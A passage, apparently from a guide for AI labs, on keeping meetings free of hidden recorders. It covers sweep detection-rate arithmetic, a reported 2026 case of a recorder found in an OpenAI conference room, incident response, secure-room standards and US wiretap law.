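Repeat sweeps rarely work that well, because the second sweep may miss a device for the same reason the first did. For example, a radio survey won't find a recorder that doesn't transmit, no matter how many times it is repeated.

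Let *u* be the share of devices that the method can never find. If u is 10%, then 50 of the original 500 devices are invisible to it. However often the team repeats the sweep, those 50 remain, along with the 9,500 empty rooms. The chance of a device therefore never falls below

**pu / (pu + 1 − p)**

With p = 5% and u = 10%, that is 50 in 9,550, or about 0.5%. In both cases in the next table, the first sweep detects 80% of all devices, so it finds 400 of the 450 visible ones.

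| Clean sweeps in a row | If every miss is independent | If 10% of devices are invisible to the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.53% |
| Many more | Approaches 0% | Approaches 0.52% |

In the second case, the third sweep adds almost nothing, and the lab would do better to spend the money on a method that can find devices the first method misses. If the team followed a radio survey with a physical search that found 80% of the remaining devices, whether or not they transmitted, the chance would fall to 0.2%. Murray recommends overlapping the procedures in a sweep so that they check one another. This helps most when the procedures have different weaknesses.

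### How long a device stays in place

Regular sweeps also limit how long a device can record. Suppose the team sweeps every *T* days, and somebody plants a device at a random time between two sweeps. On average, the next sweep comes T/2 days later. If each sweep has an independent chance d of finding the device, it takes 1/d sweeps on average to find it. The first of these comes after T/2 days, and each of the other 1/d − 1 adds T days:

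**mean exposure = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)**

For a sweep every 30 days with an 80% detection rate, this gives an average of 30 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 22.5 days. Four in five devices are found within 30 days, but one in 25 is missed by two sweeps and stays for more than a month, possibly much longer.

The formula can also help a lab decide what to pay for. A perfect sweep every 30 days would cut the average to 15 days, while the 80% sweep every 15 days would cut it to 11.25. In this example, sweeping twice as often is better than finding a flawless team.

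A spy who knows the sweep schedule can keep a device hidden longer than one who plants it at a random time. A device planted just after a sweep goes undetected for T/d days on average, or 37.5 days in the example. Irregular timing and secrecy make this harder to exploit. The US Department of Defense's 1984 instruction *DoD Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM) Survey Program* made the date and place of a coming sweep secret.

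The formula fails for devices the method can't find. If the method can't detect one device in ten, repeated sweeps will never end that device's exposure. Such a device can stay in place for years, as the Thing did for seven. It keeps recording until its battery dies, somebody removes it, or a different kind of search finds it.

The formula also assumes that the device stays in the room. An employee who carries a recorder into each meeting and takes it home afterwards won't leave anything for the sweep team to find. A lab has to address that risk at the door or during the meeting. Some organisations install permanent monitoring equipment, which the 2014 US defence instruction allows for sensitive facilities. A permanent receiver can catch a transmitter switched on between sweeps, but it still has difficulty detecting a recorder that only stores sound.

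### What is known about detection rates

The 80% in these examples is invented because there is no good public figure. Official documents partly explain why. The 1984 US instruction allowed officials to classify information about the capabilities and limits of sweep equipment as secret, so governments may have test results that they don't publish. The 2014 instruction requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to count sweep reports and the devices and hazards that teams identify. These counts can't give a detection rate, which also requires knowing how many devices the teams missed.

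Commercial standards don't supply a value for d. The National Security Inspectorate, a British body, approves sweep companies using its *Code of practice for companies that provide technical surveillance counter-measures services* (2019). The code covers staff screening, training, insurance and the upkeep of equipment, but it doesn't specify which equipment to use or set a minimum detection rate. A certificate under the code is a reason to trust how a company runs its business, but it doesn't show how likely the company is to find a device.

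Published detection rates are for single methods under favourable conditions. Zhou and colleagues tested DeHiREC in a university meeting room with 13 commercial recorders. A participant brought one in, sat in a marked chair and decided whether to turn it on. The recorder had to be on the table or chair, within the detector's range. Over 780 trials, the system detected about 86% of the active recorders and gave no alarm in about 98% of the trials without an active recorder.

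That 86% applies to a recorder about 20 centimetres from the antenna. If half of the places where somebody might leave a recorder were that close to an antenna and the rest were out of range, the detection rate for the whole room would be 43%. With p = 5%, a clean result would then leave a 2.9% chance that a recorder was present, four times the 0.7% that the formula gives with 86%. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may not work well in a room where a recorder could be anywhere.

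False alarms would also add up. If a lab put a detector at each of 20 seats, and each had an independent 1.8% chance of a false alarm, a meeting where nobody was recording would have about a 30% chance of at least one. Somebody would then have to ask a colleague to empty their pockets. Ordinary conference equipment makes false alarms more likely. When the researchers put three conference microphone systems close to the detector, it flagged them as hidden recorders in 28% of trials.

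Liu, Lin and colleagues report that their camera detection system, CamRadar, had a detection rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of about 4% in tests with 19 hidden cameras. This is encouraging for somebody checking a hotel room, but it is little evidence that a sweep would find a state's custom-made microphone. Researchers usually test products they can buy, while an intelligence service can design a device to evade sweeps.

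A lab could test how well its own contractor finds devices. A trusted person could hide harmless test devices of several kinds in some rooms and none in others, without telling the sweep team which rooms had them. If the team found 16 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, but with so few devices the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With p = 5%, the chance of a device after a clean sweep would be between about 0.4% and 2.2%. This test would be better evidence than a contractor's assurance, though the result would still depend on how closely the test devices resembled the ones a spy would use.

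### What a sweep certificate establishes

The National Security Inspectorate suggests that a sweep company's report have headings for the customer, location, date, scope of work, observations, recommendations and conclusions, but it allows companies to report verbally if the contract permits. A lab should insist on a written report, which the company may call a certificate, because the scope matters as much as the conclusion. The lab should also ask for details those headings don't guarantee: which methods the team used, how long it spent, which objects it didn't open, whether it examined networked equipment, and how it resolved each alarm.

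With those details, a certificate is good evidence that a particular team searched a particular space at a particular time and found no device. It can justify lowering the estimated chance that a device was there, though not to zero, and the size of the reduction depends on the detection rate.

A clean sweep is weaker evidence about the times before and after it. A clean sweep on Wednesday doesn't show that Tuesday's meeting was private, because somebody could have removed a recorder on Tuesday night. The result also becomes less reliable after the team leaves. Suppose a sweep reduces the chance of a device to 1%, and each day of open access adds a 0.1% chance that somebody plants a new one. After ten days, the chance of a device has roughly doubled, to about 2%.

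In 1984, the Department of Defense restricted sweeps of rooms that were open to people without security clearance and not normally used for sensitive conversations, because such sweeps had given occupants "a false sense of security". Facilities still don't get repeat sweeps automatically under the current US instruction, which recommends analysing the threat first.

A certificate is therefore most useful to an AI lab when the room stays locked from when the sweep team leaves until the meeting begins. If cleaners, visitors or other employees could get in during that time, the lab should treat the certificate as a record only of the room's condition when it was swept.

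## What to do when a device is found: the OpenAI case of 2026

A lab that finds a device has to act quickly, usually before it knows who planted it. The most detailed public example from an AI lab began at OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and led to the arrest of an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. No court has convicted him, and the claims about his conduct are allegations by prosecutors and OpenAI.

### From the find to the arrest

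According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September. If so, it was there for about two days, though a device can easily go undetected for weeks between monthly sweeps. It is unclear why staff looked there.

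Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, describes an FBI agent's affidavit, or sworn statement, to the court. According to the affidavit, executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners, and only they and their assistants could reserve it. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the room.

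OpenAI made a forensic copy of the device's memory, which let specialists examine the contents without altering the original. The specialists could not recover or decrypt any files. The company and the Justice Department describe the contents as encrypted, but the affidavit says only that they "may have been" encrypted.

The room had no camera when somebody planted the device. OpenAI had added one by 5 October, and that afternoon the camera filmed Alfozan entering and apparently checking behind the television. The footage can't show him planting the device, because staff had found it five days earlier, although a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the footage that way.

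Cameras elsewhere in the office had already filmed him near the room in September. Gioino reports that this happened on ten days, while the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives the figure as half a dozen occasions. On 28 September, he was there between 2:18 p.m. and 6:30 p.m. Prosecutors also cite questions he had asked an AI agent that OpenAI runs for its staff.

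On the day of the new footage, Alfozan allegedly left a bag unattended in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder similar to the first, which they kept.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had used its own models to understand the device and where it came from, and had identified the employee who planted it. It referred the matter to the FBI. The date of the referral is unclear, but Gioino's account suggests the company and the FBI were working together before the camera was installed. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, the main US law against intercepting private conversations.

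| Date in 2026 | Alleged event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks the internal agent about rooms and meetings | The agent's log of queries |
| September | He is near the room on several days | Office cameras |
| About 28 September | Somebody plants the device | OpenAI's analysis |
| 30 September | Staff find the device | The staff and the device itself |
| 5 October | He checks behind the television | The new camera in the room |
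| 5 October | He leaves a second recorder in his bag | The security staff who opened it |

### How far the records identify a suspect

Most of this evidence comes from records OpenAI was already keeping for other reasons. The office cameras and the query log can help narrow down a list of employees, but each would also match innocent people.

Someone can easily appear in two records by chance. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees. Footage shows 60 of them near a room on the day somebody planted a device, and the agent's log shows that 40 had asked about executive meetings. If the two groups are unrelated, the lab should expect about one person to be in both (60 × 40 / 2,000 = 1.2), even if the culprit is in neither. A third unrelated record that matched one employee in a hundred would reduce the expected number of chance matches to 0.012, so a match on all three would be hard to dismiss.

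In practice, the records are often related. For example, an executive's assistant might walk past the room every day, ask the agent about meetings and look behind the television when the picture fails. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should check whether the person's job explains the matches.

The earlier footage showed who could have planted the device, and the new camera in the room could also show OpenAI who came back for it. Few people have a reason to look behind a television in a room they are not allowed to enter. If the second recorder was Alfozan's, it is also hard to explain as a coincidence, though owning a similar device does not prove that he planted the first one.

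Prosecutors also rely on evidence from outside the office. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises their claim that a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife submitted prompts about making and using a recorder. Some prompts allegedly included identifying details of the device OpenAI found. Those details would link the account to the device but would not by themselves show who typed the prompts. Prosecutors say the account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own, and the complaint does not charge his wife.

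### An agent that could help a spy and an investigator

Over about a month, Alfozan allegedly asked the internal agent about building addresses, meeting room capacities, calendars, and where executives met outside partners. One question was "can you list today's meeting in this room".

Without an agent, an employee would have to gather this information by walking the floors, opening calendars one at a time and asking colleagues, who might wonder why or mention it to others. An agent can collect the same information in minutes without involving them. But it can also store the exact words, the account and the time of each question, which are far better evidence than a colleague's memory.

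In this case, the log seems to have helped only after the device was found. OpenAI was asked whether the queries had alerted it earlier, but had not answered by the time Gioino's article appeared. A good alert for such queries would be hard to design, because new employees ask where meetings are all the time, and a security team that investigated every such question would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

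Limiting the agent's answers would probably be more effective. If only executives and their assistants can reserve a room, the agent could refuse to tell anyone else who is meeting there today. The lab should also log refused questions, because an employee asking six times for a schedule they aren't allowed to see is a much clearer warning sign than one asking where the boardroom is. These limits wouldn't stop an insider from finding the room on foot, but they would make it harder to learn which meetings were worth recording.

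### What the recorder may have captured

In October, it was not publicly known whether the device had captured a conversation. The charge covers trying to use a device as well as using one, so it doesn't depend on whether anything was recorded. The complaint did not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

In a November court filing, prosecutors added allegations about dozens of recorded meetings, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by The New York Times and Bloomberg. The meetings allegedly covered customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, and many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date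 and content. Prosecutors wrote that he "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend". Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that they also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones.

These claims don't establish what the device behind the television recorded. OpenAI found nothing readable in its copy of the device's memory, and dozens of meetings would be a lot for one room in two days. If prosecutors are right, at least some of the recordings probably came from an earlier period or another device. It is also not publicly known whether anyone else received the recordings.

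In its first public statement, in October, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. November's allegations don't directly contradict this, because a recording of a meeting about a customer is not necessarily customer data, but they make the statement look less reassuring. Someone who read it in October could easily have concluded that little was lost. A lab that has just found a device should say what it has checked and what it can't yet read, as well as what it has found no sign of.

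### Custody, release and the defence's position

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that he had often messaged a member of the Saudi royal family on WhatsApp. The court filing claimed that this person was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that his wife and infant son left after his arrest, allegedly on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought.

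The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Tse compared the offer to a "blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" and promised to investigate who was responsible. In November, another lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release Alfozan. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) relays CNBC's account of the motion, which said prosecutors had admitted they found no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete.

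Judge Tse agreed to release Alfozan on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, referring to the suspicion that Alfozan worked for Saudi Arabia. Alfozan can still face trial for recording his employer's meetings even if prosecutors never prove a link to a government.

Alfozan was to pay half of the $1 million bond, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

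On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to flee. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition and is not a flight risk. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, but the outcome was still unclear on 5 December. The court's docket should show his current status.

### Leave the device or remove it

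Anyone who finds a device should avoid mentioning it in the room, just as sweep teams avoid discussing their work there. Someone listening live could otherwise erase the device's contents or stay away. If a meeting is under way, the chair can end it with an ordinary excuse and explain outside.

The lab then has to decide whether to remove the device. Removing it stops the recording and secures the evidence. Leaving it in place may tempt its owner to return, but the device could go on recording and the owner might retrieve it. The lab would also be knowingly allowing it to record anyone who talks in the room.

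A compromise is to take the device away, leave the room looking unchanged and watch it with a camera. OpenAI's camera filmed someone checking behind the television five days after the find, although public accounts don't make clear whether anything was still there. A lawyer should approve any such camera first, and it should not record sound. Nobody should hold a sensitive meeting in the room while the camera is running, but a few routine meetings would help keep the room from looking abandoned.

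The trap needs a time limit, because the longer it runs, the more people will notice that executives have stopped using their usual room. A week is probably long enough for somebody who wants a recording to come and collect it.

A forensic specialist should decide how to handle the device. Unplugging it can destroy the data in its temporary memory, but leaving it on may let its owner delete files remotely. If no specialist can come quickly, the lab should photograph the device where it is, write down the time and call the FBI or its local equivalent for advice.

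### Whom to tell

At first, very few people should know, because the person who planted the device may well work for the lab and an email to all staff would warn them. The head of security, a lawyer and one senior executive are enough, provided none of them is a plausible suspect.

They should also keep the investigation out of the lab's ordinary chat, calendars and shared documents. If an internal agent can read those systems, a suspect could ask it whether anyone has found a device. A calendar entry called "Camera installation, executive room" would reveal the trap. The group can meet in person and keep its notes on paper or in an account that no agent or ordinary administrator can open.

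The lab should normally contact law enforcement within hours. OpenAI did not inform the FBI after the 2023 theft from its messaging system, but it did report the device in 2026, and agents made an arrest nine days after the find. Investigators can demand records that a lab has no right to see, such as chats on another company's service. OpenAI found no readable files in its copy of the device's data, but investigators later reported finding dozens of recordings.

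The drawback is that the lab loses control over what becomes public. The complaint revealed what OpenAI's executives used the room for and what an employee could ask its internal agent. That seems acceptable when the lab would otherwise have to investigate a possible foreign spy by itself.

People whose conversations the device may have captured also need to know eventually. A customer may want to change a negotiating position, and a government may want to reconsider what it told the lab. The lab should agree with investigators on a date for telling these people, so that secrecy doesn't continue out of habit after the arrest.

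### Where to talk in the meantime

The room next door is a poor place to move conversations after a device is found, because a spy who bugged one executive room may have bugged another. At OpenAI, the second recorder turned up five days after the first.

Finding a device in one room also makes it more likely that nearby rooms contain one, so a sweep of those rooms that finds nothing is less reassuring. The lab should still sweep them, but it should not move its most sensitive meetings there the same afternoon.

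A room that nobody could have predicted is safer. The organiser can choose one at short notice, leave the location off the calendar, tell participants in person and have them leave their phones and laptops outside. The organiser should also postpone any decision that can wait a week.

### What evidence to preserve

A lab should turn off automatic deletion on the day it finds a device, before deciding who is a suspect, because some of the most useful evidence may be about to be deleted. If the lab's cameras overwrite footage after 30 days, the oldest footage on 30 September will be from 31 August. If the lab waits until 13 October to save the footage, it will have lost everything from before 13 September.

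The lab should save footage from the whole floor, door and visitor logs, queries to internal agents, and the room's calendar, starting well before the date when it thinks somebody planted the device. Alfozan's alleged questions began on 17 August, six weeks before the device was found, and a lab that saved only the last week of queries would have missed them all.

The calendar also helps the lab work out what it may have lost. If nobody can read the device's files, the lab has to assume that the device captured every meeting in the room while it was there. For each meeting, the lab should list who attended and which secrets they discussed. If investigators later find older recordings, as they say they did in this case, the lab must extend the list. It should also keep the unreadable copy, since someone may find the key.

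Staff should keep a written record of who found each object, who handled it and where they stored it. In the OpenAI case, Alfozan collected the bag from lost property and then reported that a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones and other items had been stolen from it. A defence lawyer could use that complaint, true or not, to question how carefully staff had handled the contents. Two people should open a bag together, on camera if possible, photograph each item and sign a list of what they keep and what they put back.

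## Setting up rooms for conversations that must not be recorded

A sweep misses some devices, so a lab should also make it harder to plant one. Prevention lowers *p*, the chance that a room contains a device before the sweep. In the earlier illustration, *p* was 5%, the sweep found 80% of devices, and a clean result left a 1% chance that one was present. If the lab had first cut *p* to 0.5%, the same clean result would leave a 0.1% chance. To reach 0.1% without prevention, the sweep would have to find 98% of devices.

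Prevention also helps against devices that a sweep method can never find. In the earlier example, these undetectable devices kept the chance that a device was present above about 0.5%, however often the team repeated the sweep. If prevention lowers p to 0.5%, that limit falls to 0.05%.

Restricting entry is one way to lower p. If each person who can enter a room alone has a 1 in 4,000 chance of planting a device there, p is about 5% with 200 such people and about 0.5% with 20. The real gain would be smaller, because a spy who knows who the 20 are will concentrate on recruiting one of them.

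A *secure room* is built and run so that conversations in it are hard to overhear or record. The US government publishes detailed rules for such rooms. The main one, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), covers sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms used for some of the most closely held intelligence.

### Why control must start before the room exists

In 1979, Soviet workers began building a new US embassy in Moscow under an agreement between the two governments. They cast many of its concrete parts off site, where Americans could not watch them. The Americans later found listening devices inside the concrete, and in 1985 they locked the Soviet workers out.

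These devices were part of the building's frame, so no one could simply take them away like a recorder found behind a television. American politicians argued for years about whether to demolish the building. The United States then removed the top two floors and built four new ones with American workers and materials. The embassy opened in 2000, 21 years after work began.

The technical rules for ICD 705, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), address this risk by instructing planners to agree security plans with the approving official before designing the room, ordering materials or signing contracts. A supplier that learns only afterwards that its wall panels are for a secure room has had less opportunity to tamper with them.

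Renovation creates the same opportunity in a finished building. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes how Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty.

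Most AI labs rent offices that somebody else built, but they can still control the construction work on one room. A trusted employee can watch the builders, photograph the inside of each wall before they close it, and keep the photographs for future sweep teams to check against what they find.

### What the government standard requires

The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the text of ICD 705, allows people to discuss the information it protects only in an accredited room, one that a designated official has checked and approved before anyone uses it. Agencies can grant waivers, but they must document why their work requires one.

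The directive let agencies keep using older rooms under the rules that applied when officials last approved them. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all such rooms in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Some rooms evidently still did not meet the directive 15 years after it took effect.

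Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a SCIF* gives the minimum sound rating for the room's perimeter as 45, or 50 if people will use loudspeakers or video calls. The rating is roughly the number of decibels by which a wall reduces speech. Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels, so a wall rated 45 leaves about 15 on the other side, too little to hear over the background noise of an office.

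If openings make up just 1% of a wall's area, about 1% of the sound gets through, so even a good wall reduces the sound by only 20 decibels. The conversation then reaches the corridor at about 40 decibels, and someone standing there could probably follow much of it. Vents, cable holes and the space above a suspended ceiling therefore matter as much as the wall itself. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications call for walls to be finished from the true floor to the true ceiling.

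A lab can cheaply test whether conversations in the room can be overheard from outside. One employee reads an unfamiliar text aloud in the room, while others stand in the corridor, next door and by the vents and write down every word they can make out.

The specifications cover door locks, visitors, alarms and portable devices that can record. They sort those devices by risk, and they prohibit some uses and allow others with approval. An AI lab that copies the ban on personal electronics will also need a way to approve exceptions.

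**Equipment.** Any equipment brought into the room can contain a microphone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite security researchers who disclosed in 2018 that touch panels common in conference rooms had weaknesses an attacker could have used for covert monitoring. A secure room should contain as little equipment as possible. The lab should list every item and inspect it before it enters the room, including when it returns from repair.

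**Re-inspection.** An electrician who opens a ceiling panel a year after the room is approved can compromise the room's security, so the lab should escort maintenance workers and inspect the area after they leave. The government's specifications cover both maintenance and inspections, and the latest version added sweeps to the inspection rules.

Some companies sell prefabricated secure rooms. The specifications warn that a manufacturer's claim that a room meets the standard may not be accurate, so a lab that buys one should still have the room tested after installation.

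### What the proposals for AI labs say

RAND (2024) set out five security levels for protecting model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level adds measures to the one below and is meant to stop a more capable attacker. Most of the measures concern computers and data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to cover research methods and listed hidden recorders in conference rooms as a distinct way to steal those methods. The table lists measures from both reports for rooms and the people who use them.

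| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rooms | Devices | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Nobody can read screens or whiteboards through a window; regular sweeps, for example monthly | No personal devices for AI research | Background screening, random spot checks |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Soundproofed rooms for the most sensitive talks; no Wi-Fi | Phones, watches and personal laptops stay outside in storage | Searches on leaving; remote work only from approved offices |
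| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The US government's standard | Frequent inspections of equipment on isolated networks, for example weekly | Government-style vetting; no remote work; travel limits |

For level 5, RAND suggests thorough inspections for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs. In 2024, it judged that no lab could yet reach that level and expected labs to need help from national security agencies to do so.

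*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, followed in March 2026. It uses the government's rules as the basis for Red Zones, the areas where people may work with a lab's most valuable models and secrets. These areas have soundproofed walls, wired equipment only, and entrances with two interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. A window could let someone outside film the room, and researchers at MIT showed in 2014 that they could recover speech from high-speed video of objects that the sound had caused to vibrate.

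The draft requires at least two people with the highest level of vetting to be present at all times and to escort everyone else. This makes it much harder for a cleaner or an engineer to be alone in the room and plant a device.

Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the room instead of a government official. This lets labs use the standard without a government contract, but it means nobody outside the lab has to check the room. An executive who wants a room opened quickly can put pressure on an employee more easily than on an outside inspector. A lab could reduce this problem by paying an independent company to test the room and report directly to the board.

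Experts disagree about whether labs need soundproofing and shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence thought them essential for protection against states. The intelligence specialists may know of operations that never became public, which is a reason to take their view seriously, but they are also used to working under restrictions that a research company would find painful. The study had only 20 participants, so it can't show how common either view is.

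### Protecting the conversation outside the room

Securing a room does little good if people reveal the secret before or after the meeting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, often before their release, described how it handles confidential information in February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted to a small internal group, and includes the level in the names of its chat channels and documents. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

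METR also warns staff about easy mistakes, such as discussing sensitive matters in a room with poor soundproofing or putting sensitive details in a calendar entry, which the display outside the meeting room may show to anyone walking past. An employee can also reveal something by confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

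These habits take little effort, and they reduce what an eavesdropper learns if the room's protections fail. They protect some secrets better than others. A codename can hide which company's model is under discussion, but an eavesdropper could still learn a training method by hearing someone explain it step by step.

A secure meeting room can't protect project details that staff can already see in the company's code. In a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026, people familiar with OpenAI said employees had raised concerns about this with senior leaders and the board. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

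OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called the company one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The two accounts can both be true, because some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and OpenAI was describing its controls in 2026. Outsiders can't tell from either account how many people can still read a given secret.

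### What secure rooms cost

Secure rooms slow work down. Suppose each person needs ten minutes to store a phone, pass through the entrance and collect everything afterwards. Five people then lose a total of 50 minutes of working time per meeting, or almost 17 hours a week if there are 20 such meetings. Researchers also can't look up a result or run a quick test during the discussion.

This burden matters a lot to labs because they compete on speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong measures were useful and expensive, but they disagreed about whether particular secrets were worth the expense.

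Colleagues who work elsewhere may lose access to these conversations. Two of the five researchers in the Tuesday meeting joined by video, which isn't possible in a room without networked equipment. They could travel, or use a similar room at another site over an encrypted link, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for distant offices. If the group meets without them, they will probably ask afterwards what happened, and somebody may answer in chat, creating a written record of the conversation the room was meant to protect. The chair should therefore decide before the meeting ends who will brief them, and where.

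Level 5 could exclude people because of their nationality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe limiting the most sensitive methods to people vetted by a single country and not routinely sharing them with foreign staff. A lab that recruits worldwide might have to keep some of its best researchers out of its most important discussions.

A ban on electronics also affects people who rely on medical devices. A hearing aid contains a microphone and often a Bluetooth radio, and a glucose monitor may send its alarms to a phone. If the lab takes the phone away, the wearer may miss a warning. A room shielded against radio signals would block the connection even if the phone were just outside the door.

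The lab should settle such cases before the meeting, so that nobody has to explain a medical condition to colleagues at the entrance. A security specialist can check what that model of device can store or transmit, and whether its owner can safely turn off the radio. The lab could also keep a wired listening aid in the room, or approve a glucose receiver that works without a phone. If there is no safe substitute, the lab should normally accept the device and record the small extra risk, or move the meeting to a room where the device causes no problem.

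### Three rooms compared

A lab can choose from three broad set-ups. In the middle one, participants leave phones and laptops outside, the room has no networked equipment, the lab controls who can enter, and a team regularly sweeps the room for hidden devices.

| | Ordinary meeting room | Phone-free inspected room | Government-standard room |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it makes unlikely** | Casual overhearing by people passing by | Recording by a phone, laptop or conferencing unit; a device left by someone with no right to enter | Also listening through the walls, radio signals leaving the room, and devices built in during construction |
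| **What remains** | Almost every kind of recording | Devices the sweep can't find; listeners next door if the walls are thin; participants | Mistakes in building or running the room; participants |
| **Main cost** | None beyond normal use | Lost time; no video calls | Years of planning, specialist construction, vetting and excluded staff |

For most labs, the phone-free inspected room is the best place to start. It removes the most common microphones, and a lab can set up the room in an existing office within weeks. Controlling who enters also addresses the kind of unauthorised entry alleged in the OpenAI case. A lab that expects a determined state to target its research methods has good reason to build the government-standard room too, and should start planning it well before the need is urgent.

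None of these rooms can do much to stop a participant who wants to leak the conversation. If each of five participants has a 0.1% chance of carrying a hidden recorder, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5%, five times the 0.1% chance of a planted device in a well-controlled room after a clean sweep. Searching people as they leave would catch some recorders, but a search strict enough to find a very small one would be intrusive, and few companies would want to do it every day.

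Written notes are easier to control. The lab can supply numbered paper, collect it at the end and lock it away or destroy it. People can still write down the main points from memory afterward.

A participant's memory is the hardest risk to reduce, but the lab can limit how many people hear the whole secret, for example by inviting a specialist only for the part of the meeting that needs their advice. With three participants instead of five, the chance of a hidden recorder in the example falls to 0.3%, and two fewer people can repeat what they heard. However, the two people left out might have spotted a flaw in the plan.

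## What the law forbids, permits and requires

A secure room does little to stop a participant from secretly recording a conversation, but doing so is a crime in some places. The same laws limit what a lab may record, and other laws require it to keep or report certain information. The rules depend on where each speaker is, so a lab needs legal advice for every place where it has staff.

### One-party consent under federal law

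The main US rule is in the federal Wiretap Act. Its central section, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a conversation with a device. However, people may record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant has agreed beforehand, which lawyers call *one-party consent*. This exception doesn't protect someone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong that the victim can sue over).

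Federal law allows one of the five researchers in the Tuesday meeting to record it secretly if the researcher only wants an accurate note of what people said, but not if the researcher plans to sell the lab's methods to a rival. Someone who leaves a recorder behind a television and walks away can't rely on one-party consent unless a participant agreed to the recording.

An offender can go to prison for up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* gives the maximum fines as $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. Victims can also sue. Without proving a loss, they can be awarded $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, according to Argento and Kelley's *AI Transcription and Note-Taking Technologies*, written for the law firm Littler.

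It is also a crime to use or disclose the contents of a conversation while knowing that they came from an illegal recording. A rival that buys a stolen recording therefore risks prosecution too. Read literally, the ban could also apply to a lab that finds a recorder, plays the files and circulates what customers said. The lab should let its lawyer and the investigators decide who may listen.

Federal law treats event logs more leniently than content records. The U.S. Code (2023) defines the contents of a communication as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". To protect itself and its users from fraud or abuse, a communication service provider may record that someone sent a message or made a call.

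### California's all-party rule

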